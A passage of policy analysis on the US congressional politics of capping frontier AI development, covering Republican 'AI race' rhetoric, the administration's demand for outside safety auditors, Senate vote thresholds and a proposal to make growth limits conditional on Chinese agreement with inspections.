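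Many members of Congress would have to explain their own past statements. A Republican who has spent two years talking about winning the AI race cannot easily vote for a cap, even if the president asks. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has suggested wording that might help. According to Hashim and colleagues, he argues that candidates in 2028 should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Members could use that argument to support a high ceiling or a generous growth limit, but it would be hard to use it to support a halt.

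The administration has also moved closer to regulation. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. A Republican who accepted those demands from Trump would look inconsistent if they called similar demands from Congress a surrender to China.

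Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so a president who wanted a cap would rely mainly on their votes. Few of them are attached to Trump's promise of dominance, although some might hesitate to hand him a success. Republicans could still stop the agreement in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and a treaty needs 67. A handful of Republican senators who fear a primary challenge over a "surrender" to China could matter more than the millions of voters who tell pollsters they want caution.

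The race argument is stronger against the SAFE AI Act than against a cap, because the act would restrict American companies whatever China did. A president could answer this argument by asking Congress to make any growth limit apply only if China accepts the same limit, with inspections. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, but it would give a president time to negotiate China's agreement.
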